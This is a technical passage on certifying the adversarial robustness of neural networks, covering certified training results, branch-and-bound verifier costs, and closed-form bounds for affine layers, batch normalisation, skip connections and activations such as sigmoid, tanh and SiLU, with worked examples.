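At a perturbation radius of 8/255, close to the 0.03 used in 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 27% to 36% for ReLU networks in eight years. SortNet, an architecture whose output can never change faster than its input, reaches 40.39%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and that well-tuned interval training is still among the best methods there. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate data, the results were worse in every case, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

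Some training methods still use multipliers. CROWN-IBP, an older method, uses intervals for the hidden layers and then passes linear bounds backwards from the output, which is equivalent to using one fixed set of multipliers. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, its best settings kept weight on the linear bounds until the end of training at 2/255, but almost none at 8/255. None of the methods in either 2026 comparison uses a second network to predict multipliers.

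Better verifiers have not removed the need for certified training. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their adversarially trained teachers with 1,000 seconds per image, and it verified none of the first ten images for any teacher. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.41% of images. The student withstood them on 68.39%, but the verifier could prove the student robust on 65% of images.

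Even for networks trained this way, the final check takes a long time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours for SABR. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours, and the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same. They argue that the field should train networks that can be verified quickly instead of continually raising time limits to gain a few extra proofs.

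### Millions of branches

Complete verifiers need bounds that are quick to compute even more than training does. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bound in α,β-CROWN takes about as much computation as the backward pass that computes a gradient in ordinary training, and that a GPU can process tens of thousands of branches at a time.

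If a verifier splits on whether a hidden unit is on or off, a plain linear bound can't use that information. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN adds the split as a constraint with its own multiplier and searches for good multiplier values.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN went through 142,293,985 branches in 115 seconds to prove 40 properties on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers. That is about 1.2 million branches per second. Processed one at a time at 15 milliseconds each, the same branches would take 25 days. If a single layer needed a numerical solver that ran for one millisecond per branch, it would add 40 hours, unless the solver could also work on thousands of branches in parallel. This is why closed-form solutions matter so much in practice.

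Harder properties need more branches. To verify a controller for a simulated quadrotor, the weaker but less computationally demanding of the paper's two tightening methods went through 2.6 billion branches in 58 hours. The stronger method needed 1.1 billion branches and 22 hours, and α,β-CROWN without either method did not finish in three days. Image classifiers usually need fewer branches, but each bound can involve a search for multipliers. On one small CIFAR-10 network, an earlier verifier called β-CROWN visited about 12,600 branches per verified image. Zhou and colleagues used 20 updates per bound for this group of networks, and at that setting one image would take about 250,000 evaluations.

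The amount of work also varies widely between properties. In a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN needed about a second and 13,000 branches on average for most of the easier properties. One property took 5.5 million branches and 19 seconds, and the verifier ran out of time on another.

A tighter bound reduces the number of branches but usually takes longer to compute, so the total running time can rise. On the controller benchmark, the stronger tightening method removed 96% of the branches, as mentioned earlier, but reduced the running time by only 27%. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, the same method removed 52% of the branches, but the running time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. To save time, verifiers usually compute the boxes for the hidden layers once, at the start, and reuse them for every branch. In an example from Zhou and colleagues,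 recomputing all the boxes for a network with three hidden layers can take 10 seconds per branch.

The order in which a verifier visits the branches also matters, but mainly for false properties, because one counterexample ends the search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first visit the branches most likely to contain a counterexample, and report speed-ups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10. Proving a true property requires settling every branch, whatever the order, so the computation needed for each bound remains decisive.

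General-purpose solvers are too slow for this. Zhou and colleagues tighten their bounds by adjusting one multiplier at a time, which takes little more than sorting a list of numbers. On one collision-avoidance property, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, stopped after ten iterations, and the average error was about the same. They also tried PDLP, a Google solver that suits GPUs, but with a limit of ten iterations it returned no valid bound in 48% of cases, whereas their method always returned one.

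## Affine layers: convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections

The subproblem for an affine layer has a closed-form solution that takes little more than one multiplication by a matrix, so it needs no numerical solver. Fully connected layers, convolution, average pooling and the batch normalisation of a trained network are all affine, and a skip connection can be rewritten as a short chain of simple layers.

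### The closed-form solution

For h(x) = Wx + b, the expression in the layer subproblem is

μᵀx − λᵀ(Wx + b) = (μ − Wᵀλ)ᵀx − λᵀb.

The last term is constant. The other is a sum of the products gᵢxᵢ, where g = μ − Wᵀλ, so each xᵢ can be optimised separately. The optimal xᵢ is its upper bound uᵢ if gᵢ is positive and its lower bound lᵢ if gᵢ is negative. If gᵢ is zero, any value between the bounds is optimal.

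*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses a small network whose first layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. If μ = (1, 3) and λ = (1, 0), then Wᵀλ = (2, 1) and g = (−1, 2), so the maximum is 2 + 6 = 8, reached at x = (−2, 3).

Almost all the computation is the product Wᵀλ, which backpropagation also uses to send a gradient through the layer. With n inputs and m outputs, this product takes mn multiplications.

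If μ = Wᵀλ, every coefficient is zero and the maximum is −λᵀb for any box. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, build their method on this case. Their affine subproblem has no box, so its maximum is infinite unless μ = Wᵀλ. The multipliers on a layer's output therefore determine those on its input. The 2018 dual method, by contrast, keeps the box and leaves μ free.

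### Bounds on the layer's output

The verifier also needs a box for the layer's output. The upper bound on output j is the maximum of the subproblem with μ = 0 and λ equal to −1 in position j and zero elsewhere. Changing the −1 to 1 gives minus the lower bound. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. The bounds for all outputs together are then

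- l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A positive weight carries lower bounds to lower bounds, and a negative weight swaps them. These formulas take four multiplications of a matrix by a vector. Two are enough if the verifier stores each box as a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2 (this c is not the vector in the specification):

- c′ = Wc + b
- r′ = |W|r

Here |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the centre is (0, 1) and both radii are 2. The new centre is (1, 4) and the new radii are 6 and 14, so the first output lies between −5 and 7 and the second between −10 and 18.

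For an increasing activation function, the endpoints are more convenient because l′ = h(l) and u′ = h(u). Dvijotham and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues therefore switch between the two forms from layer to layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, using the centre and radius takes 2 million multiplications instead of 4 million, and converting between the forms adds only a few thousand operations. Xu and colleagues measured 22 seconds for one pass through CIFAR-10 when training a seven-layer convolutional network on interval bounds, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary training.

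Each of these bounds is exact individually, but different outputs may reach their bounds at different inputs. Suppose the last layer has one input a between 0 and 1, and computes a score of 3a for the wrong class and 3a + 1 for the right one. The wrong score can be as high as 3 and the right one as low as 1, so the two intervals allow the wrong class to win by 2, even though its score is always 1 lower. Gowal and colleagues avoid this imprecision by merging the last affine layer with the specification. They subtract the right class's row of W from the wrong class's row before computing the bound.

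### Convolution and average pooling

A convolutional layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the numbers in a small window of its input, plus a bias. It uses the same weights, called a filter, at every position of the window. For five inputs in a row and a filter (w₁, w₂, w₃), the three outputs are Wx + b with

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | 0 | 0 |
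| Output 2 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |

The same principle applies to images, which have two dimensions and usually several channels, such as red, green and blue. The matrix is mostly zeros and repeats a few numbers many times.

Building this matrix would be wasteful. In the largest CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained, the second convolutional layer has 65,536 inputs and as many outputs. Its matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the filters contain only 36,864 different weights. A verifier never needs the matrix itself, only its products with vectors, and it can compute all of them as convolutions:

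- Wc is the ordinary convolution.
- |W|r is the same convolution with the absolute value of every filter weight and no bias.
- Wᵀλ is the transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already include for computing gradients.

Verifiers that pass linear bounds backwards through several layers have a harder task, because they must compute the combined effect of those layers. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) keeps the combined coefficients as a filter too. Combining two filters gives a wider one, so this saves less in deeper networks. For images p pixels wide and m layers of k-by-k filters, the paper's operation counts imply a saving of roughly a factor of (p/mk)⁴ over the equivalent fully connected network, ignoring constant factors. With 28-pixel images and 3-by-3 filters, the factor is about 30 for four layers. At ten layers the saving has disappeared, because the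 combined filter is about as wide as the image.

On a four-layer MNIST network with 20 filters per layer, CNN-Cert took 17 seconds on average, while an earlier method, Fast-Lin, took 173 seconds on the equivalent fully connected network. When Boopathy and colleagues gave Fast-Lin a sparse-matrix routine, CNN-Cert was only twice as fast, so most of the speedup on this network comes from skipping multiplications by zero.

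Average pooling is a convolution with fixed weights, applied to each channel separately. For a 2-by-2 window, every weight is 1/4. Since no weight is negative, the output's lower bound is the average of the four inputs' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the average of their upper bounds.

In the transposed operation, each input receives a quarter of λ from every window that contains it, so an input in two windows receives two shares and an input in no window receives zero. The faulty library in the SoundnessBench case treated every input as being in exactly one window.

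### Batch normalisation with frozen statistics

Batch normalisation rescales a network's hidden values so that training runs faster and more stably. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it as a step between an affine layer and its activation function. It subtracts a mean m from each value, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

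y = γ(x − m)/√(v + η) + β,

where v is the variance and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In a finished network, m and v are fixed numbers estimated from the training data. The formula then reduces to y = sx + t, with

s = γ/√(v + η) and t = β − sm.

For a whole layer, this is an affine map with the scales s on the diagonal of its matrix and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient of xᵢ in the subproblem is μᵢ − sᵢλᵢ, so solving the subproblem takes one multiplication per coordinate.

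Training can make γ negative, and a negative scale swaps the bounds. For example, if m = 3, √(v + η) = 2, γ = −4 and β = 1, then s = −2 and t = 7. An input between 2 and 5 gives an output between −3 and 3, where the lower bound comes from the input's upper bound. A program that scaled each bound without swapping them would return a lower bound of 3 and an upper bound of −3. The centre-and-radius form avoids this problem because the new radius is |s|r.

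Errors in the shift are harder to notice. The appendix to Wong and colleagues' paper gives the shift as β − m/√(v + η), omitting the factor γ that Ioffe and Szegedy include. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copied it would verify a different network. In the example above, omitting γ would give a shift of −0.5 instead of 7.

The verifier can also fold batch normalisation into the affine layer before it, by multiplying row i of that layer's matrix by sᵢ and replacing the bias bᵢ with sᵢbᵢ + tᵢ. After a convolution, every position in a channel shares the same s and t, so the merged layer is still a convolution. Folding removes a layer and its multipliers but doesn't tighten the interval bounds, because a diagonal map turns a box into exactly another box. Merging the last layer with the specification can tighten them, because the specification combines several coordinates.

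### Batch statistics during training

During training, batch normalisation computes m and v from the current mini-batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the mini-batch, so the layer is no longer a function of a single input vector. Wong and colleagues note in a footnote that their method formally does not cover this case.

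Treating the whole mini-batch as one large input would make the layer a well-defined function again, but not an affine one. Changing one value changes the mean and variance, which changes every other output, and dividing by √(v + η) makes the function nonlinear. The subproblem therefore no longer splits into one-variable problems. Layer normalisation has the same problem even after training, because it computes its mean and variance from the current input.

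A verifier can still bound such a layer by bounding the statistics as well. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026), which deals with networks that map functions to functions, gives a rule for this. Suppose every value in the normalisation group can move by at most r. Then the mean moves by at most r, the difference between a value and the mean by at most 2r, and the denominator by at most r. If a is the original denominator and r is smaller than a, these facts imply that an output moves by at most

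|γ|r(2 + |x − m|/a)/(a − r),

where x and m are the original value and mean. With frozen statistics, the output would move by at most |γ|r/a. For small r and a value one standard deviation from the mean, the first bound is about three times the second. Over many layers, a factor of three each time would make the bounds useless.

Certified training avoids the problem by holding the statistics fixed. In the standard recipe, described in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), the program computes m and v from the unperturbed images of the mini-batch and also uses them for the interval bounds. The layer is then a diagonal affine map within each training step. The resulting bound applies to the network with that step's statistics, not to the finished network, which uses averages over many mini-batches. The final proof is still valid because it is computed after training, when the statistics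 no longer change.

Implementations have made mistakes here. Mao and colleagues found two in published code:

- Some programs split a large mini-batch into pieces that fit in memory and add up the gradients. They computed the statistics on each piece separately, which makes the estimates noisier and defeats the purpose of a large mini-batch.
- Others used running averages for the adversarial attack and the robust loss, but the current mini-batch's statistics for the ordinary loss. The two losses therefore described two slightly different networks, and a program could not sensibly minimise a mixture of them.

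CTBENCH computes the statistics once per step, on the full mini-batch, and uses them throughout that step. Mao and colleagues point out that readers could find such errors only by reading the code line by line, which few have time to do.

Frozen batch normalisation adds no looseness of its own, but it can change how tight the bounds are elsewhere. Wong and colleagues observe that it moves ReLU inputs towards zero, where more ReLUs are undecided and the triangle relaxation is loosest. In their experience, it helped training converge but made the bounds worse. In one comparison by Boopathy and colleagues, the average perturbation certified as harmless on a small MNIST network was 0.0105 with batch normalisation and 0.0492 without it. Part of this drop reflects lower robustness, because attacks also succeeded with smaller perturbations, 0.0785 instead of 0.1488. But the certified perturbation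 shrank by a factor of almost five, while the perturbation needed for an attack shrank only by a factor of about two, so the bounds probably became looser as well.

Batch normalisation can instead help in interval training. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that interval training tends to switch ReLUs off permanently, since a ReLU that always outputs zero has a perfectly tight bound. A network with too many dead units classifies poorly. Adding batch normalisation after every affine layer kept more units active because it recentred the bounds, even though Wong and colleagues had objected to the layer for centring values around zero.

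### What a box loses

Even a sequence of purely affine layers can ruin interval bounds. Consider a layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees:

- first output: (x₁ − x₂)/√2
- second output: (x₁ + x₂)/√2

A 45° rotation turns the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 into a diamond of the same size, whose corners reach √2 along each axis. The smallest box around the diamond is a square with sides √2 times as long as the original's. The next layer receives this larger square, including the corners that no input can reach, and if it applies the same rotation, the sides of the box grow by another factor of √2.

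After ten such layers, interval bound propagation gives bounds of −32 and 32, since (√2)¹⁰ = 32. The true set is still the original square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, because ten rotations of 45 degrees make one and a quarter turns, which map the square onto itself.

Multipliers give the exact answer. To bound the first output, the verifier starts with the coefficients (1, 0) and multiplies them by Wᵀ at each layer, which rotates the coefficients instead of the box. After ten layers, the coefficients are 0 and either 1 or −1. The verifier then applies them to the true input set, the only box it uses, and gets a bound of exactly 1.

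Here the verifier could also have multiplied the ten matrices together in advance. In a real network the activation functions prevent this, and the boxes can grow just as fast. Shi and colleagues calculated that, in a network with random initial weights, an affine layer followed by a ReLU multiplies the expected box width by n/2 times the average absolute weight, where n is the number of inputs each output of the affine layer depends on.

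For a widely used initialisation, this factor is √n/4. A 3-by-3 convolution over 64 channels has n = 576 and a factor of 6, so five such layers widen the box almost 8,000-fold. The largest fully connected layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs and a factor of 45. The usual initialisations aim to keep the size of a network's hidden values stable, so most of this growth comes from the boxes rather than the network.

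Shi and colleagues instead draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. This initialisation, batch normalisation and two extra loss terms together let them train in 160 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method.

### Skip connections as a chain of simple layers

A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Residual networks, or ResNets, consist largely of blocks of the form

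y = x + V·ReLU(Wx + b).

This does not fit the chain xₖ₊₁ = hₖ(xₖ), because the final addition needs a vector from two steps earlier. Treating the whole block as a single layer would fit the chain, but its subproblem would combine an affine map with a ReLU, and such a combination is generally not simple. Dvijotham and colleagues mention in one sentence that suitable weight matrices and nonlinearities solve the problem. The idea is to carry a copy of x along:

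1. An affine layer maps x to the longer vector (x, Wx + b).
2. A component-wise layer leaves the first part unchanged and applies ReLU to the second.
3. An affine layer maps the result (p, a) to p + Va.

The first matrix is an identity matrix stacked on W, and the last is an identity matrix next to V. In the middle layer, the subproblem for each copied coordinate is to maximise (μ − λ)p between two bounds, and each remaining coordinate has an ordinary ReLU subproblem. All three layers are therefore simple. If the skip connection passes over more layers, each of them also carries the copy.

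The smallest interesting example is y = x − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is x when x is negative and zero otherwise, so the true range is −1 to 0. Interval bound propagation bounds ReLU(x) by 0 and 1, and therefore bounds y by −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are loose because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both come from the same x. Ten such blocks in a row still have a true range of −1 to 0, but the interval bounds widen to −11 and 1.

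The layer-wise relaxation gives the exact range. Let a be the relaxed output of the ReLU. The triangle requires a to be at least 0, at least x, and at most (1 + x)/2. Hence

- x − a is at most x − max(0, x), which never exceeds 0
- x − a is at least x − (1 + x)/2 = (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1

In terms of multipliers, let p be the copy of x and q the input of the ReLU. The verifier lets both vary between −1 and 1, independently of x. With a multiplier of −1 on the link to p, which cancels p, and a multiplier λ on the link to q, it has to maximise

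(1 − λ)x + λq − ReLU(q).

With λ = 0 the maximum is 1, the same as the interval bound. With λ = 1 the x disappears, leaving q − ReLU(q), which is at most 0.

### Verifiers for general computation graphs

Most current verifiers handle skip connections without rewriting the network, because they treat it as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each arrow passes a result to another operation. Xu and colleagues' library, auto_LiRPA, computes linear bounds for any such graph without loops, much as deep learning libraries compute gradients.

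Its backward mode works from the output towards the input, keeping a set of coefficients for each node. At an affine node, coefficients A on the output become AW on the input, and the algorithm adds Ab to the constant term. At an activation function, it replaces the function with a linear bound. If several later nodes use the same value, the algorithm adds up the coefficients from all of them before it processes the node that produced the value. This sum is the only extra step that a skip connection requires.

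In the example, the output x − a passes a coefficient of 1 directly to x and −1 to the ReLU. An upper bound on the output needs a lower bound on the ReLU, and a ≥ αx is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The ReLU branch therefore adds −α to the coefficient of x, making it 1 − α. The upper bound is then (1 − α)x, which is at most 1 − α.

The multipliers give the same value for λ = α, so the slope α plays the role of the multiplier. A poorly chosen slope loses the benefit. A common rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here u = |l|, so the rule sets α to 0 and the bound is 1, no better than with intervals. A verifier that searches over α finds a bound of 0.

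The rewritten chain and the graph have the same best bound if both use the same boxes and the convex hull of each activation function, because the copied coordinates pass through an identity, which is affine and adds no looseness. If the verifier also gives the two links of a copied coordinate the same multiplier, that coordinate's subproblem is zero for any box, and the multiplier passes through unchanged. Wong and colleagues arrive at the same structure, in which the network that computes the multipliers has the same skip connections as the original network, but running backwards.

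Rewriting a network with skip connections as a chain takes more bookkeeping than using a graph-based verifier, which stores each value once. A block with 65,536 inputs and one ReLU layer inside needs 131,072 extra multipliers in the rewritten form, because the copied input crosses two links. In DenseNets, where layers pass their outputs to many later layers, the copied vector also grows with depth. Rewriting is still useful for extending a proof about chains to networks with skip connections, or for using software that accepts only chains. It also addresses a limitation that Wong and colleagues saw in the 2018 dual method, which they described as restricted to networks without skip connections. The original paper presented the method for plain chains, but the mathematics also covers skip connections.

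Xu and colleagues used auto_LiRPA to train networks with skip connections to be verifiable. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation of 8/255, verified error was 67.57% for a DenseNet and 67.77% for a wide ResNet, against 66.62% for a plain seven-layer convolutional network. On TinyImageNet, at 1/255, the wide ResNet had a lower verified error than the plain network, 84.14% against 87.31%. Bounding the networks with skip connections took moderately more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified training took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training for the plain network, and about four times as long for the DenseNet and the wide ResNet.

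## Component-wise nonlinearities: ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

An activation layer is nonlinear, but it applies its function to each number separately. Its subproblem therefore splits into one small problem per coordinate:

μᵀx − λᵀh(x) = (μ₁x₁ − λ₁h(x₁)) + … + (μₙxₙ − λₙh(xₙ)).

The box also limits each coordinate separately, so the verifier can maximise each bracket by itself and add up the results. Write y for one coordinate, and μ and λ for its two multipliers. The problem is then to

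maximise g(y) = μy − λh(y), subject to l ≤ y ≤ u.

However wide the layer is, each problem has only one variable, and a GPU can solve thousands of them in parallel. (Softmax doesn't split in this way, because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs.)

### Where the maximum can be

The slope of g is μ − λh′(y). If h is smooth, g can reach its maximum only at l, at u, or at a point between them where h′(y) = μ/λ. If h has kinks, the maximum may also be at a kink. The verifier solves the subproblem by evaluating g at each of these points and taking the largest value. If λ is zero, g is a straight line, so the verifier only needs to check l and u.

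Extra candidates within the interval are harmless because g can't exceed its maximum there, but omitting a candidate can make the result too low, which is unsafe.

For ReLU, g is a straight line on each side of zero, so its maximum over the interval is at l, u or, if the interval contains it, 0. When l < 0 < u, the values of g at these three points are μl, (μ − λ)u and 0, respectively. The value at zero is the largest only if g rises before zero and falls after it, which requires 0 < μ < λ. For example, with μ = 1 and λ = 3 on the interval from −2 to 2, g is −2 at the left end, −4 at the right end and 0 at zero. The same approach works for any activation made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant.

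### Sigmoid

The sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), rises from 0 to 1. Its slope at y is σ(y)(1 − σ(y)), which peaks at 1/4 when y = 0 and approaches zero in both directions. If μ/λ is zero, negative or greater than 1/4, g therefore has no turning point and the endpoints are enough. Otherwise, write s for σ(y) and solve s(1 − s) = μ/λ:

s = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2.

These are the sigmoid's outputs at the two candidates. The inverse sigmoid converts them to inputs:

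y = ln(s/(1 − s)).

The two values of s add up to 1, so the two inputs differ only in sign.

For μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, with y between −4 and 4, s is 0.1127 or 0.8873, and y is about −2.06 or 2.06.

| y | σ(y) | g(y) = 0.1y − σ(y) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0180 | −0.418 |
| −2.06 | 0.1127 | −0.319 |
| 2.06 | 0.8873 | −0.681 |
| 4 | 0.9820 | −0.582 |

The maximum is −0.319, at y ≈ −2.06. From left to right, g rises while the sigmoid is nearly flat, falls where it is steep, and rises again once it levels off. The left candidate is therefore a local maximum and the right one a local minimum. When μ and λ are both negative, the left candidate is the local minimum and the right one the local maximum. The maximum over the interval can also be at an endpoint. If the interval extended to 12, g would reach about 0.2 there.

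A verifier that checked only the endpoints would return −0.418 as the maximum of 0.1y − σ(y), which is too low. Suppose the claim to prove is that 0.4 + 0.1y − σ(y) never exceeds zero on this interval. The claim is false, because the expression is 0.081 at y ≈ −2.06, but the verifier would accept it because the endpoints give an upper bound of −0.018. The correct maximum of 0.1y − σ(y) is −0.319, which means that σ(y) ≥ 0.1y + 0.319 on the interval. The right-hand side of this inequality is a tangent line to the sigmoid.

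The appendix to the 2018 dual paper by Dvijotham and colleagues derives the equation for s correctly and mentions the inverse sigmoid, but the displayed formulas for the candidates omit it and use the values of s as if they were inputs. In the example, following these formulas means evaluating g at 0.1127 and 0.8873, where it is −0.517 and −0.620. The largest value is then −0.418, at the left endpoint, so a program that used the formulas would return an unsound result.

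Small errors in the location of the maximum matter much less, because g is flat there. Rounding −2.0634 to −2.06 lowers the result by less than a millionth. However, the closed form is exact only in real arithmetic, so a program that computes it in floating point should add a small margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes 57 properties of activation functions as software computes them, of which only 44 hold. Examples are monotonicity, symmetry and whether an inverse function undoes the original.

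### Tanh and other functions with a formula

The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(y), which lies between 0 and 1. Setting it equal to μ/λ gives

tanh y = ±√(1 − μ/λ), so y = ±artanh √(1 − μ/λ),

provided μ/λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. With the same multipliers and interval as before, the candidates are y ≈ −1.82 and y ≈ 1.82. The maximum is 0.767, at the negative one, while the better endpoint gives only 0.599.

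The displayed tanh formulas in the dual paper give both candidates a positive sign. When λ is positive, only the negative candidate can be a maximum, so here too a program that followed the formulas would return an unsound value, 0.599. Both errors are presumably misprints. Since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1, a programmer can also convert each tanh subproblem into a sigmoid one and test a single routine.

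Other activations need only their own solution of h′(y) = μ/λ. In the next table, r stands for μ/λ.

| Activation | Candidates besides l and u | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | 0 | l < 0 < u |
| ELU: y if y ≥ 0, eʸ − 1 otherwise | ln r | 0 < r < 1 |
| Softplus: ln(1 + eʸ) | ln(r/(1 − r)) | 0 < r < 1 |
| Sigmoid | ±ln(s/(1 − s)), where s = (1 + √(1 − 4r))/2 | 0 < r ≤ 1/4 |
| Tanh | ±artanh √(1 − r) | 0 < r ≤ 1 |
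| Sine | ±arccos r, plus any multiple of 2π | −1 ≤ r ≤ 1 |

Sine can have many candidates if the interval is wide. Because g(y + 2π) = g(y) + 2πμ, the verifier needs to check only the candidates in the interval's last full period if μ is positive, or in its first if μ is negative.

### Activation functions without a formula

The equation h′(y) = μ/λ has no solution in elementary functions for some common activations, such as SiLU (also called Swish), which is yσ(y), and GELU, which multiplies y by the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. In their paper on training verifiable networks, Dvijotham and colleagues count every component-wise nonlinearity as simple, because in the worst case the verifier can discretise the interval. This is safe if h is monotone and the verifier bounds μy and −λh(y) on each piece, but not if it just takes the largest value on a grid, as the earlier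 ReLU example showed.

The sigmoid example, with an exact maximum of −0.31905, shows how quickly the two methods converge.

| Equal pieces | Largest value at the grid points (unsafe) | Piece-by-piece upper bound (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4180 | 0.3820 |
| 8 | −0.3192 | −0.2192 |
| 80 | −0.3191 | −0.3091 |
| 800 | −0.3190 | −0.3180 |

Sampling converges to the maximum much faster than the safe bound does, but always from below. With eight pieces it is only 0.00016 too low, but for a layer of 10,000 units with these multipliers and bounds, the total would be 1.6 too low. The safe bound exceeds the maximum by at most |μ| times the width of a piece, so using ten times as many pieces makes the error about ten times smaller. When μ and λ have opposite signs and h never decreases, both terms are largest at the same endpoint, so the safe bound is exact even with one piece.

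If h is smooth, the verifier can make sampling safe by adding a correction. Suppose |h″| never exceeds M and the grid points are w apart. At a maximum inside the interval, the slope of g is zero and the nearest grid point is at most w/2 away, so g at that point is at most |λ|Mw²/8 below the maximum. For the sigmoid, M is about 0.096, so with 80 pieces the correction is 0.00012. The corrected bound is −0.31898, which is much tighter than the −0.3091 in the table for the same number of evaluations. The correction doesn't require h to be monotone.

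The piece-by-piece formula in the dual paper requires h to be monotonic on each piece, because it uses the values of h at the two ends as the extremes. The paper nevertheless presents the formula as a method for general nonlinearities. SiLU does not meet this requirement, since it falls to a minimum of about −0.278 near y = −1.28 and then rises. On a piece from −2 to 0, its endpoint values are −0.238 and 0. With μ = 0 and λ = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.238, but the true maximum is 0.278. Using the true range of h on the piece instead of the endpoint values fixes this.

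A verifier can often avoid grids by solving h′(y) = μ/λ numerically. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, observes that the derivatives of nearly all published activation functions have at most three monotone intervals, on which they fall, rise and fall again. SiLU's derivative changes direction at −2.3994 and 2.3994, and GELU's at −√2 and √2. Each interval contains at most one solution, which bisection can find to any accuracy. The verifier needs at most three searches per unit and a small margin to cover the remaining error.

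For example, for SiLU with μ = 0.5 and λ = 1 on the interval from −4 to 4, the only solution is y = 0. There g is 0, while at both endpoints it is about −1.93, so the maximum is 0. This agrees with the formula g(y) = y(1/2 − σ(y)), which is never positive because its two factors never have the same sign.

*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) takes a different approach that uses only the function's definition. It computes linear bounds on an activation, and for a given slope μ/λ, finding the right offset is the same problem as maximising g. The program fits a candidate line to sampled points, estimates how far to shift it with a local search, and then uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, to prove the result or correct it. This usually takes less than a hundredth of a second. At close to that limit, a layer with 10,000 units would take over a minute and a half on one processor, which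 is far too long for branch and bound.

Any verifier must work with the function the network actually computes. Some networks replace the normal cumulative distribution function in GELU with an approximation based on tanh, and a proof for one version doesn't automatically cover the other.

### Interval bounds

To compute the box for the next layer, the verifier solves the same scalar problem with μ = 0 and λ = 1 or −1. The interior candidates are then the points where h is flat. If h never decreases, its lowest value on the interval is at l and its highest is at u, so its bounds are h(l) and h(u).

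*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) calls this computation trivial for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The resulting box is also as tight as possible. The coordinates vary independently and each function is continuous, so the layer can output every point in the box.

Activations that are not monotone need one more check. For a function that falls to its lowest point and then rises, Meyer's rule uses the global minimum as the lower bound if the interval contains the point where it occurs, and the smaller endpoint value otherwise. This covers SiLU and GELU. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, near y = −0.75. For y between −3 and 1, the endpoints of SiLU would give the range −0.142 to 0.731, but the correct range is −0.278 to 0.731. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the same property to pass boxes through the SiLU units of Mamba,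 a model for long sequences.

Sine has infinitely many peaks and troughs. Its upper bound over an interval is 1 if the interval contains π/2 plus a multiple of 2π, and its lower bound is −1 if the interval contains −π/2 plus a multiple of 2π. Any bound not set this way is the value of sine at one of the endpoints.

A verifier can bound SiLU using operations it already supports, by multiplying y by σ(y), but the bounds are loose, though sound. For y between −1.5 and 5.5, σ(y) lies between 0.18 and 0.996. If the verifier treats the two factors as independent, its lower bound for the product is −1.49, about five times as far below zero as SiLU ever goes. Paulsen and Wang found that auto_LiRPA's linear lower bound for the product on this interval was also much looser than one computed for SiLU as a whole.

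### The sign function

A layer can be simple even if its function is discontinuous. Binarised networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, because such networks need little memory and computation. If the interval contains zero in its interior, g equals μy + λ to the left of zero and μy − λ from zero onwards. The largest value is therefore the largest of four numbers:

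- μl + λ, at the left endpoint
- λ, which g approaches as y rises towards zero
- −λ, at zero
- μu − λ, at the right endpoint

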